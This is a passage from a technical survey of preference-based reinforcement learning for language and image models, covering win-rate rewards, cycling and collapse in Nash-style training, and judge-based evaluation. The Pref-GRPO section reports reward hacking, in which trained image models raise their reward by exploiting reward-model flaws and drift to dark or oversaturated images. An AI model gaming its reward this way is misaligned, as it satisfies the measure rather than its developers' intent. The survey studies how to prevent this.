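Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested the effect of removing the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and pools of eight responses, using a reward model that scores each response separately. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6% and the score on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1. Two variants that also rewarded diversity gained 5.3 and 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, though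 one lost 0.9 points on Arena-Hard. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This pattern fits the explanation that the division amplifies noise, since an automatic check of a mathematical answer has almost no noise. But leaving out the division also changes the size of the updates, which may account for part of the gain. The experiment used ordinary scores, but the arithmetic is the same for win rates, so with a soft-probability judge it makes sense to subtract one half and multiply by a fixed constant.

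### Turning scores into win rates

The most direct test of win rates against scores comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. When the reward model UnifiedReward scored each image separately, its scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. Both are reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated.

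Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, has a second model compare the images in pairs and uses the win rates as rewards. This changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so they added a control experiment. They kept UnifiedReward's scores but used them only to decide which image in each pair won, then trained on the resulting win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval both measure how well images match their prompts.

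| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark images even without the pairwise judge, according to Wang and colleagues, who show sample images as evidence. The conversion had a much smaller effect on the benchmarks. It contributed 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gained on UniGenBench over training on scores, and the pairwise judge contributed the other 5.14.

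Wang and colleagues attribute the reward hacking to an "illusory advantage". UnifiedReward gives similar images almost the same score, and dividing by the scores' small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. They argue that win rates are more spread out and so avoid this problem. But Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so its advantages are just as large on average. Win rates based on scores can even exaggerate small differences, because a gap of 0.001 between two scores counts as a full win.

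A more likely explanation is that win rates limit the advantage an outlier can get. With scores, an image whose score stands out from seven nearly identical ones can have an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates, the advantage in a pool of eight can't exceed 1.53 if no two scores are equal. An image that exploits a flaw in the reward model is therefore reinforced less. Training on the scores without the division would help test this, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

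In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. The small drop is unsurprising because random reversals shrink every expected margin by a fifth without changing which response is ahead on average. A judge that consistently favored dark images would be a harder test because its bias could change which response is ahead.

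Comparing all pairs was practical because the judge processed many comparisons in parallel. Calculating the rewards for one step took 7 seconds with pools of eight responses, compared with 3 seconds when each response was scored separately. With pools of sixteen, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The number of requests matches one comparison per pair, so these times don't include judging each pair in both orders.

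### Separate advantages for separate qualities

A win rate merges everything the judge cares about into one number, and a model can raise that number by improving whichever quality is easiest to improve. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by calculating several advantages per response. Their method, GPRL, uses the General Preference Model as its judge and treats each pair of numbers in a response's vector as a separate dimension of preference. It uses three dimensions and works as follows:

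1. The model writes eight responses, and the judge compares all pairs separately in each dimension.
2. In each dimension, a response's score is its average result against the other seven. This is a log-odds score, not a win rate.
3. GPRL divides the scores in each dimension by their standard deviation in that dimension.
4. It adds up the three results, using weights that the judge sets for each prompt, and uses the total as the advantage in GRPO.

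The third step stops a dimension from dominating just because its scores vary more. The judge learns the dimensions from data, without preassigned meanings. Umer and colleagues loosely interpret theirs as helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

GPRL also monitors each dimension's share of the total variance. If the shares move too far from where they started, a controller lowers the weight of the dimensions that have grown and strengthens the penalty for leaving the reference policy. It relaxes both once the shares recover.

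Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes over the prompts. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 with 8-billion-parameter judges.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry judge | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one dimension | 44.21% | 41.07% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, three dimensions, one shared scale | 52.34% | 47.86% | 2,104 |
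| GPRL, three dimensions, separate scales | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

GPRL leads GRPO by 14.6 points. Most of that lead comes from using three dimensions instead of one. Scaling each dimension separately adds about four points and shortens the answers by a quarter, whereas the same type of judge made answers much longer under SPPO and GPO. Going beyond three dimensions didn't help, and with six the win rate fell slightly to 55.74%. Umer and colleagues suspect that the extra dimensions contain mostly noise, which the scaling then amplifies, as GRPO's scaling does with near-ties.

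These results don't show that representing cycles helps. The one-dimensional version uses vectors of length 1, and three such vectors can already form a cycle, although Umer and colleagues treat this version as equivalent to a single score per response. The gain from using three dimensions instead of one therefore comes from describing preferences in more detail, which may or may not involve cycles.

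Switching off the controller lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three passes and by 8.7 after five. This is also puzzling, because the controller acts only when drift exceeds 0.2, and measured drift was only 0.11 after three passes without it. Drift may have been higher earlier in the run.

On other benchmarks, GPRL's lead over GRPO was smaller. GPRL scored 8.33 on MT-Bench and GRPO scored 7.69. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, the scores were 37.98 and 35.41. On Arena-Hard, GPRL won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8%, which is too few wins for the difference to mean much. All the main results come from one starting model and one set of preference data, so the size of the gain could be quite different with other models or data.

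### Pairwise comparisons in released models

NVIDIA trained a released model using pairwise comparisons, but not win rates. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes GRPO with 128 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 judgments per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a ring and compared each only with its two neighbors. This took 16 judgments per prompt, and each response appeared once in first position and once in second.

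The judge was a version of Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, that NVIDIA had trained to reproduce people's ratings. It reads two responses, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also rates, on a scale from 1 to 6, which response is better and by how much. A response's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. The second scale matters only when the two responses' scores are equal. It then separates them by 1 to 5 points, which can be more than the largest possible gap between unequal scores (4 points).

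Helpfulness scores suit a ring better than win rates would. If we arrange the running example in the ring A, B, C, D and rank the responses by win rate against their neighbors, the ranking is A, C, B, D. The ring A, C, B, D gives the ranking A, B, C, D, and the ring A, B, D, C puts C first. Each response has only two opponents, so its win rate depends heavily on which two they are. A score from 1 to 5 depends less on the opponent, and the pool's average score can rise as the model improves. Comparing only neighbors also misses nearly all cycles, since the only cycle it can reveal is one that runs through all 16 responses.

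During training, the responses became much longer, mostly in the reasoning that the judge didn't see. NVIDIA added a length adjustment that favors short responses within each pool and sums to zero across the pool. It also gave the shortest response a bonus if its reward was in the pool's top fifth. Length then fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Because the adjustment has a fixed total, Gao and colleagues' formula applies to it too, and GRPO gives it about 7% more weight than NVIDIA specified.

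A later model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), returned to comparing all pairs of responses to get high-quality training signals. Its judge, method of combining scores and length adjustment followed the earlier recipe.

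## Preventing oscillation and collapse over repeated training

Online training makes hundreds of small updates, and each one changes the opponents the policy faces next. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it. It can also collapse onto a single response if that response is better than all the others, even if only slightly.

### Why a policy circles

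Suppose a model answers a prompt with rock, paper or scissors. The judge prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors, each 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability one third. If the model starts out answering rock slightly too often, paper has the highest win rate, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors wins most often, so training shifts the model toward scissors and then back to rock.

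With the exponential update behind SPPO, the circles also get wider. With a step size of 5, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(5 × win rate). Near the equilibrium, each round takes the policy a twelfth of the way around the circle and 15% farther from its center. A policy that starts with 34% rock has about 37% rock after one lap of 12 rounds. The circle widens because each update moves the policy along a tangent, which takes it slightly outside the circle. Smaller steps slow this down but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.5, a lap takes 109 rounds and widens the circle by 20%.

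The example with explanations of inflation behaves the same way. With the step size of 2 used earlier, each lap around the equilibrium takes about 59 rounds and widens the circle by about 40%. SPPO's published experiments ran for only three rounds, so they are a poor test of whether it circles.

### Three settings that decide whether training settles

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues also studied what happens when IPO training is repeated. Their model of one round is

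π_{t+1}(i) is proportional to π_t(i)^α × π_ref(i)^(1−α) × exp(β × w_t(i))

where w_t(i) is response i's win rate against that round's opponents. The model has three settings, and α and λ both range from 0 to 1:

- **α** is how far the reference policy follows the current one. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 it is always the latest model.
- **β** is the step size. A larger β makes the policy respond more strongly to differences in win rate.
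- **λ** is the on-policy share, the fraction of opponents that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source.

Let a be the margin in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, so that each winner wins with probability ½ + a. If the fixed reference and the fixed opponents are both uniform, the equal mixture is unstable when

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

A policy that starts near the equal mixture then spirals away from it and keeps oscillating. If α is 1, any positive β and λ satisfy the condition. SPPO has α = λ = 1 because it uses the latest model as both its reference and its only source of opponents.

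Chen and colleagues also proved that training converges from any starting point, for any preference matrix, if

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1

Here ‖P − ½‖ is the spectral norm of the margin matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For rock-paper-scissors, this norm is √3 × a.

With a = 0.2, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, convergence is guaranteed for β below about 2.89, and the equal mixture is unstable for β above 7.5. Between these values, a policy that starts close enough to the equal mixture returns to it, but the theorem doesn't cover more distant starts.

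The guarantee is much weaker for large sets of responses. The spectral norm is 0.55 for the four explanations of inflation, so with the same α and λ, β must be below 1.82. With a thousand possible responses, the norm can be so large that β has to be below about 0.003. The theorem shows which way to change the settings, but not what values to use for a language model.

Iterative DPO has a similar instability condition, with 16a² in place of a². In the example, the equal mixture loses stability at β = 1.875 instead of 7.5. DPO fits log-odds, which change four times as fast as win rates when a comparison is nearly even.

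### Collapse onto one response

Without a cycle, repeated training can instead collapse onto one response, even if that response is only slightly preferred. Suppose X beats Y 51% of the time, and both start with equal probability. X's win rate against any mixture of the two is one percentage point higher than Y's. With α = 1 and β = 5, X's odds over Y grow by about 5% per round, and after 100 rounds X has 99.3% of the probability.

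A fixed reference limits this. With α = 0.9 and a reference that gives both responses equal probability, X's share settles at 62%. But if X beat Y 70% of the time, its share would settle above 99.9% with the same settings.

Chen and colleagues proved the general result for strongly transitive preferences without equivalent responses. With α = 1, the best response's probability approaches 1. With α below 1, no response's probability falls to zero, but a single response's probability can still get arbitrarily close to 1 as β/(1−α) grows. A more varied reference policy doesn't prevent this, because repeated updates outweigh it.

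It is doubtful that a high on-policy share causes collapse, although the theorem also lists it as a cause. In the simulations described below, the final policy was slightly more varied when λ was higher. The best response beats the fixed opponents too, so adding more of them doesn't remove its advantage.

Collapse is sometimes the intended result. X is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy produces only X, and training should approach that policy. Collapse is harmful when the 51% comes from a small bias in the judge, or when users want variety. It is also hard to reverse, because once the model almost never produces Y, the judge has almost no chance to correct the preference.

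### The HelpSteer simulations

To test these results on real ratings, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA data set in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and turned the difference in ratings into a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. This gave 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they left out the rest.

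They then calculated how a policy over the four responses would change over 3,000 rounds. On the cyclic matrices, raising either α or βλ increased the average size of the oscillations. In one example, the policy converged at α = 0.45 but oscillated when they raised α to 0.9 or βλ to 8. The size of the effect varied a lot between matrices. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising either setting drove the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, close to zero. The same patterns appeared when they re-estimated example matrices from only five votes per pair.

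The simulations support the theorems for small pools, but they did not involve training a language model. They are also weak evidence of how common cycles are. Only 1.6% of the pools were cyclic, and choosing a quality at random for each pair could create a cycle that no person's preferences contain. For example, A might beat B on correctness, B might beat C on verbosity, and C might beat A on coherence.

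### Averaging past policies

A policy can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it, even when its average over time is close to the equilibrium. Convergence theorems therefore distinguish the average policy from the last one, and SPPO's theorem covers only the average.

Developers could use the average policy by saving every checkpoint and picking one at random for each request. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, reject this because storing and running every past model would take too many resources. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, has the same drawback because each round finds the best response to an equal mixture of all past policies. The mixture converges to the equilibrium.

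Nash-EMA, one of the methods that Munos and colleagues tested on text summarization, is an approximation that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps a moving average of the model's parameters and uses the averaged model as the opponent. With slower averaging, the averaged model beat the last model 66% of the time, but with faster averaging it won only 48%. Averaging a neural network's parameters is not the same as mixing its policies, so the convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't apply.

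### Keeping a fixed reference policy

If α is below 1, the fixed reference policy keeps pulling the model back. This can stop the circling, but it also changes the policy that training settles on. The strength of the pull is

τ = (1−α)/β

With fully on-policy sampling, any policy that training settles on is the equilibrium of a game in which each player is penalized by τ times its KL divergence from the reference. Munos and colleagues proved that this equilibrium exists and is unique.

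The table shows the penalized equilibrium for the explanations of inflation, with a uniform reference policy.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | D | Highest win rate against this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 52.8% (A) |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 50.4% (C) |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 50.0% |

Even the stronger penalty does little harm here, because no opponent wins more than 52.8% of the time. The harm can be much greater if the reference policy hardly ever produces the good responses.

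Two pairs of settings can have the same penalty, and therefore the same target, but behave differently. In rock-paper-scissors with a = 0.2 and λ = 1, both α = 0 with β = 10 and α = 0.5 with β = 5 give τ = 0.1. Training circles with the first pair, but with the second it settles if it starts near the equal mixture. Developers can make training more stable without changing its target by lowering β and raising α together.

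### INPO and Nash-MD

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, a training method built on this principle. Each update stays close to the fixed reference policy, which limits reward hacking, and to the current policy, which keeps the updates stable. If updates weren't kept close to the current policy, each round would jump to the best response to it, as in the example with α = 0. INPO's exact update is the formula above with λ = 1 and α = 1 − βτ.

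If β shrinks as 2/(τ(t+2)) in round t, the last policy and the average policy both converge to the penalized equilibrium. After T rounds, the last policy's KL distance from that equilibrium is at most 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C is at least 1. Both guarantees assume exact win rates and a limit on how far any response's probability can move from its value under the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues note that no one has verified this limit and that enforcing it would not be straightforward.

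In practice, INPO samples two responses from the current model, records which one wins, and trains on a squared loss that, on average, has the same solution as the exact update, so it doesn't need to estimate win rates. Starting from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over earlier methods, including SPPO. These scores come from finished models, so they don't show whether the extra pull prevented oscillation during training.

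Nash-MD, the main method of Munos and colleagues, uses the same two pulls but compares each response against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, rather than the current policy alone. The mixture's probabilities are proportional to π_t^α × π_ref^(1−α). With exact preferences and the same shrinking step size, the last policy's KL distance from the penalized equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Unlike INPO's bound, this one doesn't require a limit on the probability ratios. It is still loose, since guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 with τ = 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates.

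For language models, Munos and colleagues set the reference policy's weight in the opponent separately. In their summarization test, another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the trained models. The table shows how often each version beat the one trained by pure self-play, where the weight is 0.

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the self-play model |
|---|---|
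| 0.125 | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% |
| 1 | 21.1% |

A small share of the reference policy seems to help, although the dip at 0.25 suggests that differences of a few points are noise. A large share clearly hurts. Even against the reference policy, the model trained only against that policy won 94.3% of comparisons, while the self-play model won 98.3%. Munos and colleagues used the same training settings for all versions and say they meant the experiment as an illustration, not as proof that one method is better.

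### Looking one step ahead

Plain self-play circles because each update responds to opponents that the update itself makes out of date. An extragradient method corrects for this by trying out each update first:

1. Make an ordinary update to get a provisional policy.
2. Measure win rates against the provisional policy.
3. Go back to the original policy and update it with these new win rates.

In the opening rock-paper-scissors example, with a step size of 5 and no fixed reference, ordinary updates move the policy 15% farther from the equilibrium each round. Extragradient updates with the same step size bring it 12% closer.

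EGPO combines this method with a fixed reference policy. Zhou and colleagues proved that the last policy's distance from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. If the win rates contain random errors, the distance shrinks at the same rate down to a floor that depends on the size of the errors. EGPO can also get within a small distance ε of the unpenalized equilibrium in about 1/ε updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, while SPPO's average policy needs about 1/ε².

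In language-model experiments, EGPO beat several earlier methods after the same number of passes over the data. It may have used more compute, though, since the exact version of EGPO needs two sets of win rates per update.

Optimistic methods avoid the second set by predicting the next win rates from the last two rounds. A response whose win rate rose from 0.50 to 0.53 is scored as 0.56. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this method the last policy converges to the equilibrium itself, without any penalty. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. This holds for A, B and C alone but fails once D is added, because the equilibrium gives D zero probability. Since a language model can always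 produce some hopeless response, the condition is unlikely to hold over all its possible responses.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies the optimistic approach to language models in a method called ONPO. According to Zhou and colleagues, ONPO's guarantee covers only the average policy, which gets within ε of the equilibrium in about 1/ε updates.

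The table compares the guarantees.

| Method | Policy that converges | Target | Does the guarantee assume exact win rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average | Equilibrium | Yes |
| INPO | Average and last | Penalized equilibrium | Yes |
| Nash-MD | Last | Penalized equilibrium | Yes |
| ONPO | Average | Equilibrium | Yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | Equilibrium, if it includes every response | Yes |
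| EGPO | Last | Either | No, but errors limit how close it gets |

All of these theorems also treat the policy as a list of probabilities that training can set freely, but in a neural network, changing one response's probability changes others too.

### When win rates are only estimates

A model can't learn from a response it never samples, whatever the step size. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the number of comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, INPO can make about 9 billion comparisons and still have at least an even chance of remaining far from the equilibrium. This is a worst case, but a collapsed policy has the same difficulty when it almost never samples the response that would beat it.

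The proposed solution is a second policy that searches for opponents in parts of the game that training has covered poorly. Nan and colleagues tested a practical version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it consistently outperformed the comparison methods using the same amount of compute.

Estimation errors matter less when the model's training data already include the relevant responses. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies preference models that represent each response by a vector, much like the General Preference Model. It proves that if developers compute the penalized equilibrium from an estimated model, that equilibrium's shortfall against the strongest opponent is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Halving a small error therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. A weaker penalty makes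 the bound larger, and without a penalty, the paper's argument gives only a bound proportional to the error itself.

### Changing the game

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to write one that the judge prefers. The Leader tries to give a response that does well even against the best reply.

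In the running example, the best reply to A beats it 55% of the time, the best reply to B 70%, to C 60% and to D 90%. The Leader therefore gives A, whose best reply wins least often, and the Follower answers with C. If the Follower then tries to improve on C, it gives B, and after B it returns to A. The responses still cycle, but they now form a series of alternatives that a user could choose from.

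Pásztor and colleagues proved that the game has a unique solution when both players are penalized for departing from reference policies that can produce every response. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomizes, so the Leader has no mixed strategy to cycle around. They also argue that training is more stable because the Follower is given the response it has to beat, instead of having to predict a changing opponent's response. This is plausible, but the existence of a solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

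In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently beat models from standard reward training and Nash methods, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash model. The Follower also improved responses from other models without further training. But it always starts from an existing response, so its answers take two rounds of writing, an advantage over models that write only once.

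A simpler change is to train each policy against several opponents at once, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. They also penalized the policy for moving away from a reference model, and they report better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. If the opponents include past versions of the model, a new policy can't do well just by beating the latest one, which should discourage cycling.

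### What to monitor

Developers can't calculate the stability conditions for a real model, because they would need the full preference matrix. They can still look for three warning signs.

The clearest sign of circling is a model that beats its predecessor but loses to an older version. A full cycle can take dozens of rounds, so developers should keep checkpoints from throughout training and compare the newest model with all of them. These comparisons should show each pair of responses in both orders and use a judge that played no part in training. If the model is circling, developers should lower β first, raising α to match if they want to keep the same target. If that doesn't help, they can lower α on its own, which strengthens the pull toward the reference policy but moves the target closer to that policy.

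Falling entropy is a sign of collapse. Developers can estimate it by sampling ten responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and counting how many are meaningfully different. Some decline is normal when one answer is clearly best. A decline is more worrying when fresh comparisons show that people like another answer almost as much as the one the model has settled on. The remedy is to lower α. If α is 1, lowering β only delays the collapse, because nothing pulls the model back.

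Rank reversals between rounds can reveal a cycle before the model's overall win rate does. Developers can find them by keeping a fixed pool of responses for each prompt and recomputing each response's win rate against the current model. A single reversal is weak evidence of a cycle, since rankings naturally change as weak opponents disappear. If the top rank keeps moving from A to C to B and back to A, and the pattern persists with more votes per pair, developers can lower λ by adding opponents from a fixed source. At λ = 0 the reversals stop, but the model then learns only to beat the fixed opponents.

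## Testing the trained model when preferences are cyclic

Developers often test a trained model by its win rate against one fixed baseline. When preferences are cyclic, a model can beat the baseline and still lose to a model that the baseline beats. Suppose four models each always give one of the four explanations of inflation. With B as the baseline, A wins 70% of its comparisons and C wins 40%, so A looks much better than C, yet C beats A 55% of the time. The winner also depends on the baseline, since C has the highest win rate against A and B has the highest against C.

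A cycle between models does not prove that the judge's preferences between responses are cyclic. Suppose responses have a quality from 1 to 9, the judge always prefers the better one, and three models each give three responses equally often. The first model's responses have qualities 2, 4 and 9, the second's 1, 6 and 8, and the third's 3, 5 and 7. The first model then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine.

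### How the baseline changes AlpacaEval's rankings

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much non-transitive preferences matter on AlpacaEval, which normally compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo. They took existing answers from 20 models and used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities.

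They first chose sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts were inconsistent. They counted an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so a prompt was also inconsistent if, for example, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. The table shows the results with this rule and, in brackets, without it.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
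|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% (0.25%) | 21.37% (1.12%) |
| Large, then small | 5.96% (1.24%) | 22.48% (0.25%) |
| Small, then large | 3.98% (0.99%) | 22.86% (1.86%) |
| Both small | 8.45% (2.86%) | 20.87% (1.99%) |

Most of the inconsistencies were near-ties, not cycles. For the three closely matched models, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 68 of 805 prompts with the tie rule and 23 without it. On 22 of those 23, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one verdict. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of non-transitivity, but in this test only one prompt supports that. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made its verdicts depend less on order but raised the number of inconsistent prompts from 68 to 153.

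A second measure predicts each win rate from the other two with the Bradley–Terry formula and records how far off the prediction is. It was about twice as high for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for GPT-4 Turbo. But win rates can depart from the Bradley–Terry formula without violating transitivity. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. The formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo's answers would also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but the actual figure was 72%. Xu and colleagues call this a subtle violation of transitivity, although it satisfies even the strong form.

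Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences contained no cycle among the 20 models, but the rankings still changed with the baseline. When each model was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on the position of 61% of models on average. This can happen without a cycle because different baselines are guaranteed to give the same order only if preferences are strongly transitive. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since closely matched models easily swap places.

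Xu and colleagues then compared all 190 pairs of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, which rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. They checked this ranking against the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Both correlations in the table would be 100% if the two rankings were identical. The last column, calculated from the Kendall correlation, gives the number of model pairs whose order differs from the Arena's.

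| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| All pairs | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| All pairs, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Comparing all pairs corrected the order of four or five pairs, while controlling for length corrected 17 or 18. The test probably favored length control because the Arena ranking was adjusted for style, but length control is still the better first step for a developer with a limited budget.

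Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) needs fewer pairings than comparing every pair of models. It adds models to the ranking one at a time, and each new model is first compared with a randomly chosen one. After each comparison, SWIM refits the scores and pairs the new model with the closest-scoring model it hasn't yet been compared with. The number of opponents for each new model grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings instead of 190. Without length control, SWIM agreed with the Arena almost as well as comparing all pairs did, and better than AlpacaEval did. Xu and colleagues did not test SWIM with length control.

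### Choosing a baseline

If a single baseline is unavoidable, it should be about as strong as the models under test. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation between the single-baseline ranking and the all-pairs ranking ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the baseline. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set. On about 500 prompts it beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts don't help rank the others.

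A poor baseline also raises the number of prompts a test needs. Suppose two models get different results against the baseline on some prompts, and one does better on 55% of those. Detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 prompts on which the results differ. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and nearly 1,400 with o3, so 750 are too few in either case.

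Comparing all pairs brought the rankings only slightly closer to people's. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.495 for all pairs, compared with an average of 0.480 over the 22 baselines. The main benefit of using all pairs is avoiding an unlucky choice of baseline.

### Why preference data point to win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They require two things of a score:

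- For one prompt, one response i and one opposing response j, the score is h(P(i,j)), where h is a function that always rises with the probability of winning.
- If a model is a mixture of two others, its score is the same mixture of their scores. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

The result follows quickly. Any model is a mixture of models that always give one response, and prompts and opponents can be split up in the same way. The second condition therefore reduces the score to an average over single comparisons, and the first fixes the value of each:

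score = average of h(P(i,j)) over the prompts, the model's responses i and the opponent's responses j

If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. The theorem rules out several common alternatives. Average reward is a valid score only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs does not account for how often the model would produce those responses. DPO's training loss can improve while the win rate falls, so Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing checkpoints by win rate.

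The theorem leaves the developer to choose the prompts, the judge, the function h and the opponent. The choice of h can change which model scores higher. For example, a model that wins 99% of the time on one prompt and 45% on another has a lower average win rate than one that wins 75% on both, but twice the average log-odds. The choice of opponent matters even more when preferences are cyclic. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, one policy has the highest score against every opponent, whatever h is, but under cyclic preferences there may be no such policy.

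The second condition also limits what a test against a fixed opponent can show. A mixed policy's win rate against that opponent is the weighted average of its responses' win rates, so always giving the best of those responses would do at least as well. Such a test therefore cannot show any advantage of mixing responses, which the equilibrium policy does when the best responses form a cycle.

### Exploitability

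A better measure for a policy that aims at the equilibrium is its exploitability, the most by which any opponent can exceed a 50% win rate against it:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ beats π) − ½

This number is never negative, because a policy wins half its comparisons against itself, and it is zero exactly when the policy is an equilibrium. Hosseini and colleagues use the duality gap, which is twice this number when the two players have the same options. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a small gap as a certificate that competing policies can barely exploit the model. They contrast this with training against a fixed opponent, which gives no guarantee against stronger opponents.

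The table compares two policies for the running example, one that always gives A and the equilibrium policy.

| Opponent always gives | Win rate of always giving A | Win rate of the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 81% |

With B or D as the only baseline, the equilibrium policy looks clearly worse than always giving A. Only a comparison with C shows that always giving A has an exploitability of 5 percentage points, while the equilibrium policy has none. Exploitability does not satisfy Zhang and Ranganath's second condition because it has no fixed opponent. Always giving A, B or C has an exploitability of 5, 20 or 10 points, respectively. The average of these, weighted by each response's share in the equilibrium policy, is 10 points, but the exploitability of the equilibrium policy itself is zero.

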